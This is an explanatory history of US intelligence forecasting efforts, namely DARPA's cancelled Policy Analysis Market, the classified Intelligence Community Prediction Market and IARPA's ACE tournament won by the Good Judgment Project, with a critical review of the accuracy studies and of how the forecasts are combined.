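# US intelligence forecasting after the Policy Analysis Market: the classified market, IARPA's tournament and the Good Judgment Project

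## The Policy Analysis Market and its cancellation in 2003

The Policy Analysis Market (PAM) was a planned online market in forecasts about the Middle East. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, paid for its development from 2001. The Pentagon cancelled it on 29 July 2003, a day after two senators denounced it as a betting parlor for terrorism. Trading had been due to begin some weeks later.

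US intelligence agencies tried crowd forecasting again. From 2010 to 2020 they ran a market on a classified network, where analysts traded for points. From 2011 to 2015 they funded a research tournament, which a university team called the Good Judgment Project won. All these efforts are based on the idea that many people's judgments, suitably combined, can give a better probability than a single expert's. They differ in how they collect the judgments and in what participants can win.

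### Markets, polls and scores

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain government falls by December, and nothing otherwise. A price of $0.60 implies a probability of about 60 percent. A trader who believes the probability is 75 percent expects to gain 15 cents on each contract and has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up, while one who believes it is 40 percent has a reason to sell, which pushes it down. The price settles where buying and selling balance, and people outside the market can read it as a forecast.

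When few people trade on an obscure question, a buyer may find nobody selling. Designers avoid this problem by using a market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell and adjusts its price after each trade. On average, it loses money to traders who know something its price does not yet reflect. The sponsor covers the loss and gets the traders' information in return.

In a prediction poll, people state probabilities directly instead of trading. The organizers score each person once the outcome is known, and a formula combines the answers into one forecast.

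The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. It has two forms, and for yes-or-no questions the two-sided score is twice the one-sided score. If a forecaster gives an event a 70 percent chance and it happens, the one-sided form counts only the "yes" answer: (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09. The two-sided form adds the squared difference for "no", to which the forecaster gave 30 percent: 0.09 + (0 − 0.30)² = 0.18. Two-sided scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong answer, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.5. The Good Judgment Project's figures use the two-sided form.

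Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome also rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 70 percent and states it can expect a two-sided score of 0.42. Stating 90 percent to sound more decisive raises the expected score to 0.50, which is worse.

### What DARPA paid for

PAM originated in 2000, when Michael Foster, who ran the National Science Foundation's quantum computing research program, persuaded DARPA to fund work on prediction markets. Robin Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* is the most detailed account of the project. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, helped design the market and resented its end. Some of the archive's account of the cancellation is unreliable, but it covers the design more fully than any other source.

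Field studies had already found that such markets beat existing institutions at forecasting elections, the weather and printer sales. In its first call for proposals, in May 2001, DARPA in effect asked for evidence that they would also work on defense problems. Two small firms won contracts that December. Neoteric Technologies worked with professors at the University of Iowa. PAM was the project of the other firm, Net Exchange, which the Caltech economist John Ledyard had founded. Net Exchange worked with Hanson and David Porter, and later with the Economist Intelligence Unit, a sister company of *The Economist*.

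DARPA eventually named the wider program FutureMAP, and in 2002 it placed the program in its Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter. The placement was unfortunate because Poindexter and his office were both already controversial. Poindexter had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra scandal, and an appeals court had overturned his convictions for lying to Congress. His office also ran Total Information Awareness, a project to search public and private databases for signs of terrorist planning, which had already alarmed Congress.

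The market was to cover Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. For each country and each quarter, traders would forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth, US military activity and US financial involvement. They would also forecast broader measures, including world trade, US military casualties and western casualties from terrorism. That made about a hundred base markets. Net Exchange had first planned to cover the whole world, but the Economist Intelligence Unit charged too much for judging afterwards how much instability each country had seen.

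The designers cared most about combinations of events. A government that is thinking of pulling its troops out of Saudi Arabia wants to know what would follow if it did, and separate prices for withdrawal and for unrest cannot tell it that. PAM's website explained the idea with a worked example, which Looney (2004), in *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence*, reproduced:

| | Iraqi regime survives a month of war | Iraqi regime does not | Total |
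|---|---|---|---|
| Jordanian monarchy overthrown | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
| Jordanian monarchy survives | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
| Total | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

These prices imply a 35 percent chance of an overthrow. The chance is 60 percent (0.30 / 0.50) if the Iraqi regime survives and 10 percent (0.05 / 0.50) if it does not. A trader who thought 60 percent was too high could bet against that figure alone, without taking a view on whether the Iraqi regime would survive.

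The drawback is that the number of prices grows exponentially with the number of events. Eight yes-or-no events have 256 joint outcomes, and so 255 independent prices, and with that many contracts, traders in a small market rarely find someone to trade with. In Net Exchange's first trial, a dozen students traded for real money over a few days and made only about a dozen trades, which Hanson calls "a serious failure". The team then ran laboratory experiments in which six traders had five minutes to set 255 prices, and compared two new mechanisms with a traditional one. A market maker that handled combinations was the most accurate, and the project spent most of its second-phase money building it at full scale.

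The team set aside $50,000 to cover the market maker's losses, which limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars, though Hanson told reporters the ceiling was $100. By July 2003 the plan was to begin on 1 September with one hundred testers, each given $100 to trade with, and to admit the public on 1 January 2004. Hanson attributes this small first round to doubts about funding. Looney, who worked from the project's website, describes a larger launch on 1 October, with up to 1,000 traders at first and at least 10,000 by January.

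PAM was open to the public largely because Hanson's team had considered markets inside government and found them impractical. Bets between agencies would have moved money from one to another depending on events, which raised legal problems, and no single agency wanted the market enough to host it. Forrest Nelson, one of the Iowa professors in the program, told Nextgov (*Is there a future for futures trading?*) that his group had wanted a small, secret market on terrorist attacks, with traders from the CIA and the FBI. The intelligence agencies' next market ran on a classified network and used points instead of money.

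### The cancellation

The project was in danger before the public had heard of it. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had spent months fighting Total Information Awareness, and by July the Senate's defense spending bill cut all funding for Poindexter's office. The House bill did not, and negotiators from the two chambers still had to settle the difference. Wyden and Byron Dorgan of North Dakota had that negotiation in mind when they called a press conference on Monday 28 July.

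The transcript *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003) shows the two senators reading from the market's website. They said that in three days the Pentagon would start signing people up to bet on whether Yasser Arafat would be assassinated, whether the king of Jordan would be overthrown and whether North Korea would launch missiles. Wyden argued that terrorists could profit from attacks they were planning or place false bets to mislead the authorities, because the site promised that DARPA would not see traders' identities. He said that $600,000 had been spent so far and $8 million requested for the next two years.

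Wyden said that he and Dorgan were relying on the website alone. Hanson complains that nobody in Congress asked whether the charge was true before the program ended. Wyden said he had written to the Pentagon for details of its research, including this program, and never got an answer. Hanson is wrong that DARPA "said nothing". The Sun Journal reported statements on both Monday and Tuesday in which the agency defended markets as often better than experts. But Dorgan said the Pentagon took the web page down within a couple of hours.

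The Pentagon cancelled the program on Tuesday 29 July. *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme* (Mark 2003) reports that John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, told a morning hearing that he had contacted the program's director and that the Pentagon had agreed to stop. *Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market* lists the first wire story on Warner's remarks at 15:26 GMT, late morning in Washington, and a story on Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, at 16:19. Wolfowitz was testifying on Iraq before the Foreign Relations Committee. In an exchange with Barbara Boxer of California, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 108-255*, he said that he had learned of the program from that morning's newspaper and that it would be terminated. Boxer also wanted the careers of its inventors to end. DARPA's director, Tony Tether,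 confirmed the decision in a press release the same day.

According to Hanson's archive, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld announced the cancellation, but the hearings and the times of the wire reports show that Warner and Wolfowitz spoke first. A Reuters headline from 30 July suggests that Rumsfeld then said the decision was his, and it may well have been.

Poindexter's departure took longer than Hanson's "the next day" suggests. By 31 July, according to The Washington Times (2003), an unnamed defense official had told reporters that Poindexter would offer his resignation within a few weeks, and the two senators were already writing as if he had gone. His resignation letter, dated Tuesday 12 August and made public a day later, gave 29 August as his last day. In it, according to CBS News' *Poindexter Quits Over Betting Flap*, he complained that politicians and the press had engaged in distortion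 but conceded that a contractor had made the distortion possible with "some extremely bad examples" that nobody had approved.

### Would PAM have taken bets on attacks?

Hanson answered at the time, in Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future*, that "there was no intention of trading in individual terrorist attacks". The list of planned markets supports him, since it consists of totals and indices by country and quarter. Even so, a market in western casualties from terrorism depends on the effects of attacks, and one large attack could decide it. Dorgan told reporters on 29 July that people could have wagered on the number of US soldiers killed, and the designers did plan such a contract.

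The website fits Hanson's account less well. He describes the offending items as colorful examples that Charles Polk, Net Exchange's president, had put in the faint background of a sample screen. But the screen listed the overthrow of Jordan's king beside Arafat's assassination and the North Korean missile attack, and the site's main lesson on how to trade used the same overthrow as its example. The plans also provided for adding contracts on specific events as situations arose. Anyone reading the site in July 2003 had good reason to expect markets in coups and assassinations.

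In its May report to Congress, DARPA itself had illustrated FutureMAP with the question "Will terrorists attack Israel with bioweapons in the next year?", which the senators quoted in a letter that Scoop printed. DARPA later described the research in *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003) as meant "to predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks". Hanson's unqualified "falsely" is therefore accurate only about Net Exchange's plans. The senators misdescribed what Net Exchange was building, but their description was close to what DARPA had told Congress the money was for.

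The strength of the objections also depends on which market one has in mind, but the fear that terrorists would get rich was weak in either case. In Wyden's own example, a contract cost five cents and paid a dollar, so a $100 stake would have earned a profit of at most $1,900. The actual profit would have been smaller, because a market maker raises its price as someone buys. Looney notes that oil and stock markets already offer far larger gains to anyone who knows of an attack in advance.

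Manipulation is a harder problem, because someone who wants to mislead analysts does not need to make a profit. Net Exchange had studied it in the laboratory from the start, and DARPA's release still named it as an open challenge. The release also raised the problem that traders can lose money when their warning works. If the price of an assassination contract rises and guards prevent the killing, the traders who gave the warning lose their money, and traders who foresee this will not buy. Looney calls the objection a straw man, since PAM was unlikely to list such contracts. That is a reasonable defense of a market in Egyptian growth or Syrian unrest, but not of the market described in DARPA's release. Looney concluded that PAM would have done best on background conditions and much less well on immediate threats, and he recommended an internal market for government analysts.

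The Pentagon later told the Senate that it had spent $619,750 on PAM. When the money stopped, Net Exchange had used about two thirds of its second-phase funding and was still building the full-scale market maker. Neoteric had not yet chosen its topics, and half a dozen research teams with new grants of $100,000 each had barely started.

PAM left no forecasting record. Its website had carried a chart in which markets predicted hostilities better than analysts' reports did, but the chart was not based on PAM trades. Nobody found out whether enough well-informed people would have traded for a few tens of dollars, or whether the government would have learned anything from their prices that its analysts did not already know.

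## The classified Intelligence Community Prediction Market, 2010 to 2020

US intelligence agencies opened the classified Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) in 2010, seven years after the Pentagon dropped PAM. Unlike PAM, the ICPM ran long enough for researchers to compare its prices with what happened.

### How the market worked

Two bodies started the market: the office for Analytic Integrity and Standards, which works under the Director of National Intelligence, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies. Participation was voluntary and open to government employees and contractors with top-secret clearance, according to *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022). *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman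 and Horowitz, 2022) cites an estimate of 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, or about 44 each. Only several hundred people traded regularly, so the number of forecasts per person varied widely.

Samotin and colleagues say that the market used points instead of money to avoid potential conflicts of interest. They do not elaborate, but an analyst who had bet money on a coup could profit from secrets that the government had paid to collect, and might write reports with the bet in mind. Using points also meant that bets could not move money from one agency to another, a problem that had discouraged PAM's designers from building an internal market.

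Neither of these works quotes a founder citing PAM as a reason for using points or a classified network. Ciocca and colleagues list PAM among the earlier programs and mention the controversy that ended it, but they do not connect that controversy to the ICPM's design. The psychologist David Mandel later remarked that the ICPM came close to what Looney had proposed in 2004, an internal market for government analysts. That resemblance does not show that anyone at IARPA was following Looney's advice or trying to avoid a similar controversy.

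Questions had to be narrow enough for the market's administrators to settle. In their 2018 study of the market, Stastny and Lehner gave an invented example in which an intelligence report states with "moderate confidence" that a country will be more at risk of widespread internal violence, a claim too vague to score. The corresponding market question asks whether two named groups will have a lethal confrontation before 1 January 2014, defined as at least 100 deaths within a week, with at least 10 on each side. This question is narrower than the report's claim, because widespread violence could break out without those two groups fighting each other. To settle such a question, administrators looked to the BBC, Reuters or *The Economist*, or to at least two independent reports. If the answer was still in dispute, they could consult outside experts or void the question.

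### A test against intelligence reports

Stastny and Lehner tested whether the market was more accurate than the agencies' own written analysis. They drew 99 forecasts from 41 reports dated between October 2012 and May 2014, which covered more than 30 regions. Each report gave the consensus of analysts from several agencies who were among the most expert on its topic. The researchers turned 71 of the forecasts into precise questions like the one above and left 28 in language closer to the original, such as whether "elements of" a group would "seek to confront" a militia. Government reviewers who did not trade on the market checked the wording before the administrators posted the questions.

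The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so Stastny and Lehner asked five experienced analysts to infer the probabilities. For each question, a reader wrote down a personal forecast, read the whole report, and gave the probability it implied. The reader then adjusted that figure for events since publication and revised the personal forecast. The readers had demanding jobs and could not cover every question, so sixteen questions had a single reader and none had all five. Stastny and Lehner compared each inferred probability with the market price on the day the reader submitted it.

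Their main measure was absolute error, the distance between the probability and the outcome. If a forecaster gives an event 70 percent and it happens, the error is 0.30. Always answering 50 percent gives an error of 0.50.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.302 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading the report | 0.371 |
| Probability inferred from the report, adjusted for later events | 0.394 |
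| Probability inferred from the report as written | 0.416 |

The market's traders had more recent news than the reports, because questions were posted 13 to 237 days after the reports were published. If the extra news explained the market's lead, the lead should have grown with the delay, but it shrank. Adjusting the reports for later events also closed only about a fifth of the gap. Stastny and Lehner concluded that the lead came mostly from the forecasting method, though they allowed that the traders together may have known more than the analysts who wrote the reports.

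Both the market and the reports overestimated how often events would happen. Of the 24 events to which the reports implied a probability of 60 to 80 percent, 8 happened, as did 4 of the 15 that the market put in that range. Of the events given a probability of 20 to 40 percent, 1 of 29 happened for the reports and 4 of 35 for the market. Other studies had found experts' forecasts much better calibrated, and Stastny and Lehner suspected that the questions in their own study were unusually hard.

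In 37 cases, a reader finished one of the reports and moved their own forecast away from its conclusion, for example by inferring 75 percent from the text and then lowering their forecast from 60 to 25 percent. The reader became more accurate in 32 of those cases. These cases are a small part of the data, but they suggest that the reports' analysis of causes helped some readers even when they rejected the prediction.

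### Mandel's objections

Mandel, who had earlier studied the accuracy of Canadian intelligence forecasts, reanalyzed the data in 2019. He thought it was too soon to call the market more accurate than the reports.

Mandel's central objection is that readers' own opinions influenced the probabilities they inferred from the reports, which were supposed to reflect only the reports. A reader who has just written down a personal forecast cannot easily forget it a few pages later, and Mandel found a correlation of 0.52 between the personal and inferred probabilities. Stastny and Lehner had anticipated the problem and checked how often the two probabilities fell on the same side of the average inferred probability for that question. This happened 61 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected from unbiased reading, and they judged the effect small. As Mandel noted, their check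 ignores how far apart the two probabilities were. But some of the correlation he found would be expected even from unbiased reading, because sensible personal forecasts and sensible reports are based on the same facts. Readers' opinions evidently had some influence, but neither calculation shows how much.

Mandel also found that the reports scored best with the readers whose own forecasts were most accurate. Across the five readers, the correlation between a reader's own accuracy and the reports' accuracy was 0.98, so the reports might have scored quite differently with other readers. However, the readers did not all answer the same questions, and a reader who happened to get easy ones would have scored well on both measures.

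Nobody tested whether a reader would infer the same number from the same report twice. The study's figures support Mandel's worry. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the readers' inferred probabilities differed by 50 percentage points or more. Stastny and Lehner had already argued that officials receive forecasts in words, so a fair test should use the words. That is a good defense if the aim is to measure what a report conveys. If experienced analysts cannot agree on whether a passage means 20 percent or 70, a policymaker will not do better. But using the words means the study partly measured how clearly the reports were written, and the writers' private judgment may have been better than 0.416 suggests.

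On the one-sided Brier score, the inferred probabilities averaged 0.252, about the score from answering 50 percent every time. The readers' own first forecasts averaged 0.194. Stastny and Lehner were not surprised, because earlier research had found that deep expertise adds little to geopolitical forecasting. Mandel answered that this might explain why the readers would match the government's chosen experts, but not why they clearly outperformed them. He suspected that the reports looked worse than they were because it was difficult to infer probabilities from them.

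Stastny and Lehner did not report the result most damaging to the market. Mandel found no significant difference in accuracy between the market and the readers' own first forecasts, and after reading the reports, the readers were marginally more accurate than the market. Stastny and Lehner's checks do not address this. The table above shows the market ahead of the readers, but it uses absolute error, which rewards extreme forecasts. Someone who thinks an event is 70 percent likely can minimize the expected error by forecasting 100 percent. Mandel used the Brier score, which does not reward this exaggeration. The market's lead over the reports may therefore come from asking capable analysts for numerical forecasts, and owe little to combining them.

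Mandel listed other differences that could explain the lead. Traders chose which questions to answer and when, could change their minds, and found out how accurate they had been. They were also volunteers, and people who enjoy making numerical forecasts may be better at it. Report authors usually work on topics that managers assign and face more pressure to answer for mistakes, and their reports already combine several people's opinions. Stastny and Lehner's checks account for most of the effect of later news but do not rule out the other explanations.

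Two of Mandel's complaints matter less. The market also beat the reports on the 71 precisely worded questions, so the 28 vague ones do not explain the result. Mandel also objected, correctly, that the study lacked an independent check on how questions were resolved. He thought subject-matter experts had judged the outcomes, but according to Stastny and Lehner, the administrators resolved all 99 questions without them.

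Mandel proposed a cleaner trial in which analysts working in the usual way and traders on the market would answer the same questions. Some analysts would use the agencies' approved verbal terms and others would give numbers. *Intelligence After Next*, by Stratman, Patel and Scannell, recommends a permanent crowd platform partly for a similar purpose, to let the agencies find out whether their judgments are consistently more accurate over time.

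### Why the market closed

IARPA develops new methods and then looks for an agency to run them. One interviewee told Samotin and colleagues that the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies, took on the ICPM and then handed it back. By this account, IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside their research mission, and nobody else would take responsibility for bringing the forecasts into intelligence reports. The market's funding ran out in 2020.

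Few reports had used the market by then. Another interviewee estimated that 10 to 20 finished reports cited it over its lifetime, or one to two a year. The same person thought analysts might have cited it more often if its output had fitted the agencies' rules for documenting sources.

Ciocca and colleagues see the ICPM's fate as part of a wider pattern that US defense officials call the "valley of death", in which research agencies stop funding a technology before it is mature enough for users to take it over. They argue that forecasting programs were especially vulnerable because many began without a clear user in mind and because a probability is harder to show off than a new aircraft. They think this gap did more than political sensitivity to hold such programs back.

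### Why analysts and policymakers did not use the forecasts

Between June 2021 and May 2022, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, half of whom had spent 12 years or more in government. The interviews covered the ICPM and Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), IARPA's research tournament. No interviewee knew of any attempt to include forecasts from ACE-style polls in a finished intelligence report. The researchers grouped the answers under five explanations, and one person's answer could count toward several.

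| Explanation for the lack of use | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Lack of interest in numerical probabilities | 56% |
| Doubt or ignorance about accuracy | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

The gap between the top three and the bottom two is statistically significant, but the differences among the top three are not. Samotin and colleagues warn that their interviewees may not be typical of the profession and that people can be wrong about causes. They found interviewees through earlier forecasting projects and academic contacts, and asked some of them to suggest colleagues. Their key question asked how new forecasting programs could get past the research stage, but they coded the answers as explanations of past failure.

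The wording of that question is a bigger problem. Ciocca and colleagues almost certainly drew on the same interviews, since both works are based on 25, Horowitz is an author of both, and several quotations match nearly word for word. According to their appendix, interviewers introduced the question by saying that earlier efforts had ended "mostly for bureaucratic reasons". People who have just heard this are likely to talk about bureaucracy, so the 60 percent deserves little weight.

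The two works also give conflicting accounts of the interviewees' experience. Samotin's team say everyone had first-hand experience or knowledge of the ICPM and ACE, while Ciocca's team say some had no experience with geopolitical forecasting. The published list includes a former Canadian ambassador. Eight of the 22 people on it held fellowships at Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania center that Horowitz directed.

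Interviewees said that no agency had the job of spreading new analytic methods across the intelligence community, and that analysts gained nothing professionally by citing the market. Some analysts may have seen it as a threat, because it gave a junior analyst's forecast the same standing as a senior one's and kept a record of who was wrong. One interviewee thought that mid-level officials would be "very apprehensive" about this record.

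Several interviewees doubted that better probabilities would change decisions. One said that most high-stakes choices do not depend on whether the chance of an event is 20 or 40 percent. Another complained that the tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful", because they favored questions with measurable answers over those that policymakers faced. The forecasts also lacked a systematic account of the reasoning behind them. Most of the people who spoke to Ciocca and colleagues still wanted percentages instead of words such as "likely", which the agencies' 2015 standards define as 55 to 80 percent.

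Others did not believe in the forecasts or had never heard how accurate they were. One former analyst had assumed that the traders were bored colleagues without real work. Samotin and colleagues attribute such views mainly to a lack of awareness, because they consider the market's advantage over traditional reports established. Mandel's reanalysis suggests that an analyst who saw little "added value" in the market's prices may have been right, at least for analysts who already made good forecasts.

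Hardly anyone blamed the software or the method's opacity. Samotin and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because so few people had tried to use the forecasts in their work.

Many interviewees thought that a senior official who asked for crowd forecasts could overcome most of these obstacles. One suggested putting some in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary prepared for the president, because offices compete to appear there. Sixty percent also supported requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it, though opponents expected analysts to treat this as a formality. Ten interviewees said the Office of the Director of National Intelligence should run a future platform, and eight named the National Intelligence Council, which had previously given the ICPM back.

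## IARPA's ACE tournament and the Good Judgment Project, 2011 to 2015

While the classified market was starting up, IARPA also paid outside researchers, through a program called ACE, to look for better ways of combining forecasts. Jason Matheny, the program's manager, presented a draft plan to possible bidders in May 2010. IARPA called for proposals on 30 June, and the teams it chose began forecasting in 2011.

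### What IARPA asked for

Earlier research had found that two simple ways of combining judgments, the plain average and the ordinary prediction market, were hard to beat. In its call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), IARPA asked for methods substantially more accurate than both, perhaps by giving more weight to forecasters with good records. Bidders could not propose a conventional market or pay people for accuracy, though they could hand out certificates, medals and pins.

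Five teams won contracts. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* lists the lead contractors as George Mason University, the University of California, Berkeley, Applied Research Associates, Draper Laboratory and Jacobs. George Mason University (2011) reported that its contract was worth $2.2 million. Berkeley's team was the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers soon ran mainly from the University of Pennsylvania.

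Each team recruited its own volunteers and built its own website, but all answered the same questions, about 100 a year. Every question needed a deadline and a source that would settle it. In Good Authority, Mellers and Michael Horowitz gave examples such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011 and how low the price of Brent crude oil would fall by the following February.

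IARPA scored each team's combined forecast for every day a question was open and averaged the results, which rewarded teams for being right early. Suppose a question runs for 100 days and the answer is yes. A team that gives 50 percent for the first half and 90 percent for the second has daily Brier scores of 0.50 and then 0.02, an average of 0.26. A team that gives 90 percent throughout scores 0.02.

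For a baseline, government evaluators recruited a separate group of forecasters and took the plain average of their probabilities. The teams had to beat this average by 20 percent in the first year, 35 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and at least that much in the fourth. Matheny (2010) had shown bidders a more demanding draft in *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, with five years of work and a target of 65 percent in the fourth. IARPA renewed the contracts one year at a time and could drop any team that made too little progress.

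### The results, and when the rivals left

Good Judgment beat the government's baseline by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second, according to Tetlock's account, quoted in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019). A 60 percent improvement means a Brier score 60 percent lower, for example 0.15 instead of 0.375. The project had therefore passed the final-year target by the end of the first year.

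Other figures are lower. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) puts the project's lead over the plain average in a control condition at up to 60 percent. *HFC Proposers' Day* (Goldstein, 2016), a presentation by an IARPA program manager, reports an improvement of "more than 50 percent" over benchmark methods and calls it the largest in the published research on human forecasting. Good Judgment seems to have at least halved the error of a plain average. Goldstein put the typical ACE score at about 0.15, which is roughly what someone would get by giving a 72 percent chance to every event that happened and a 28 percent chance to every event that did not.

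Secondary accounts disagree about how long the other four teams kept competing. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company that grew out of the project, wrote that Good Judgment was 35 to 72 percent more accurate than four other teams in a four-year program, which suggests that all five lasted to the end. But Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that IARPA stopped funding the others after the second year, and the company's history, *Superforecasters smashed all accuracy records in their first-ever competition*, also describes Good Judgment as the only team in the last two years. The contest between five teams therefore ran from 2011 to 2013. Mellers and colleagues write that the project won "by a wide margin each year", but the last two victories can only have been over benchmarks.

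Good Judgment's margins over its rivals also partly reflect recruitment. Mellers told Luckbox that her team had signed up more people than the others, between 3,000 and 4,000 in each of the first two years. Eva Chen, who worked for a losing team and later joined Good Judgment, gave another explanation in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'*. She said her old team had concentrated on algorithms, while Good Judgment had first tried to improve the forecasters.

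### Training, teams and superforecasters

Good Judgment had thousands of volunteers, so it could test its ideas by random assignment. In the first year some volunteers were trained in probability, others learned to build scenarios, and a control group had no training. The probability course taught people to start with how often similar events had happened, average estimates from different sources, and watch for common biases such as overconfidence. Later the project merged the two courses into one that took about an hour.

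Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6 to 11 percent lower than untrained ones, and the advantage appeared in all four years. That is a large improvement for an hour of training. Some of it came from extra effort, since trained people made more forecasts per question, but Kokotajlo reports that the training also seems to have had a direct effect. When forecasters tagged their explanations with the principles they had used, only comparison with similar past events correlated with better accuracy. That may be because people used this principle most on questions where good comparisons existed.

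The project also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, and the teams did better every year. This result was not obvious in advance. People who work alone make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out in an average, while teammates can talk each other into the same mistake. But teammates can also share news and challenge weak arguments.

According to Tetlock, teams were on average 23 percent more accurate than individuals, but only about 10 percent more accurate than "the wisdom of the crowd" (the combined forecast of people working separately). The smaller figure is the better guide to what teams would add for an intelligence agency, because an agency with many forecasters can easily average their answers.

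At the end of each year the project picked out the most accurate 2 percent of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and grouped them into teams. The first five teams, with 12 people each, started in the second year. Their scores did not fall back toward the average, as would be expected if the first year's results had been luck. Around 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, compared with about 2 percent expected from luck alone. Over the four years, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

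The project chose superforecasters for their results and then gave them better teammates, so comparing them with ordinary forecasters measures the effects of both individual skill and team environment. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), the project's main paper on the group, lists ability, skill at the task, motivation and a richer environment as four explanations for their success. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* adds that members of the elite teams were more likely to share news and question one another. A cleaner test would have returned a randomly chosen portion of the top 2 percent to ordinary teams.

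The project also studied what distinguished good forecasters in general. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. The better forecasters scored higher on tests of intelligence and political knowledge and were more willing to consider evidence against their own views. They also worked harder, and according to Mellers and colleagues, how often people updated their forecasts was the best single behavioral predictor of accuracy.

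### Combining the forecasts

In the last step, a formula combined thousands of individual probabilities into one. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters who had been accurate or had put in more effort. It then averaged the forecasts as log-odds and moved the result closer to 0 or 1.

Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 80 percent is odds of 4 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. They are zero at 50 percent, positive above it and negative below. Suppose three equally weighted forecasters give 60, 70 and 80 percent:

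| | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 60% | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| Second forecaster | 70% | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| Third forecaster | 80% | 4.00 | 1.39 |
| Average of the log-odds | 71% | 2.41 | 0.88 |
| Average, doubled | 85% | 5.81 | 1.76 |

A plain average gives 70 percent, so averaging the log-odds barely changes the answer here. Most of the change comes from the doubling. The project estimated the multiplier from earlier results rather than fixing it at two, and a multiplier below one would have pulled the forecast toward 50 percent.

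Moving an average forecast closer to 0 or 100 percent can make sense because forecasters may know different things. For example, an event might start out at 50 percent, and three people might each find an independent clue that would justify 70 percent by itself. Someone who knew all three clues should add up the log-odds, which gives about 93 percent. The average of the three forecasts stays at 70 percent, as if there were only one clue. Doubling the log-odds of that average gives 84 percent, which is still too cautious but much closer.

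If all three people read the same newspaper article, 70 percent was already the right forecast. Raising it to 84 percent is overconfident and worsens the expected two-sided Brier score from 0.42 to 0.46. The right multiplier depends on how much information the forecasters share, which nobody observes directly. Superforecasters discussed their questions in teams, so they should have gained less from the adjustment. This fits Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler's statement that aggregation formulas have not, in general, made superforecasters much more accurate.

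The method can also push a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose a certain kind of coup happens 10 percent of the time, and three analysts with independent evidence each raise their estimate to 30 percent. Together their evidence justifies a forecast of about 86 percent. But because 30 percent is below 50, doubling the log-odds lowers the forecast to about 16 percent. The formula assumes that a forecaster with no evidence would start at 50 percent, which is a poor assumption for rare events. A multiplier estimated from hundreds of past questions can work well on average and fail badly on a question like this one.

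It is hard to say how much of Good Judgment's lead came from the formula. The 60 percent figure from Mellers and colleagues compares the formula with the plain average in a control condition, so it probably includes some of the benefit of training, teams and selection. A comparison with the intelligence agencies' own market provides better evidence and is also the basis for the project's most famous claim.

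### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 percent?

On 1 November 2013 David Ignatius wrote in The Washington Post (*More Chatter Than Needed*) that the project's top forecasters had beaten the average intelligence analyst by about 30 percent, even though the analysts could read intercepted messages and other secrets. The column was about National Security Agency surveillance, and Ignatius used the figure to argue that more secret data does not necessarily produce better judgment. He attributed the finding to an unnamed participant in the project and did not explain what the figure measured.

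People usually cite a later study for the claim. *Assessing the Accuracy of Geopolitical Forecasts from the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prediction Market* (2015), by Goldstein, Hartman, Comstock and Baumgarten, compared Good Judgment with the ICPM on 139 questions that ran from fall 2013 to early summer 2014. The market's average Brier score was 0.23. Good Judgment's best method scored 0.15, which was 34.7 percent better when calculated from the unrounded scores.

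This study cannot have been Ignatius's source. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when his column appeared. They suggest that he may have seen results from the previous year, when superforecasters answered more than 100 questions, but they do not know. Tetlock later gave a similar figure, saying that the project had beaten the agencies' market by "25 or 30 percent", but he was comparing it with the market's prices, while Ignatius had written about the average analyst.

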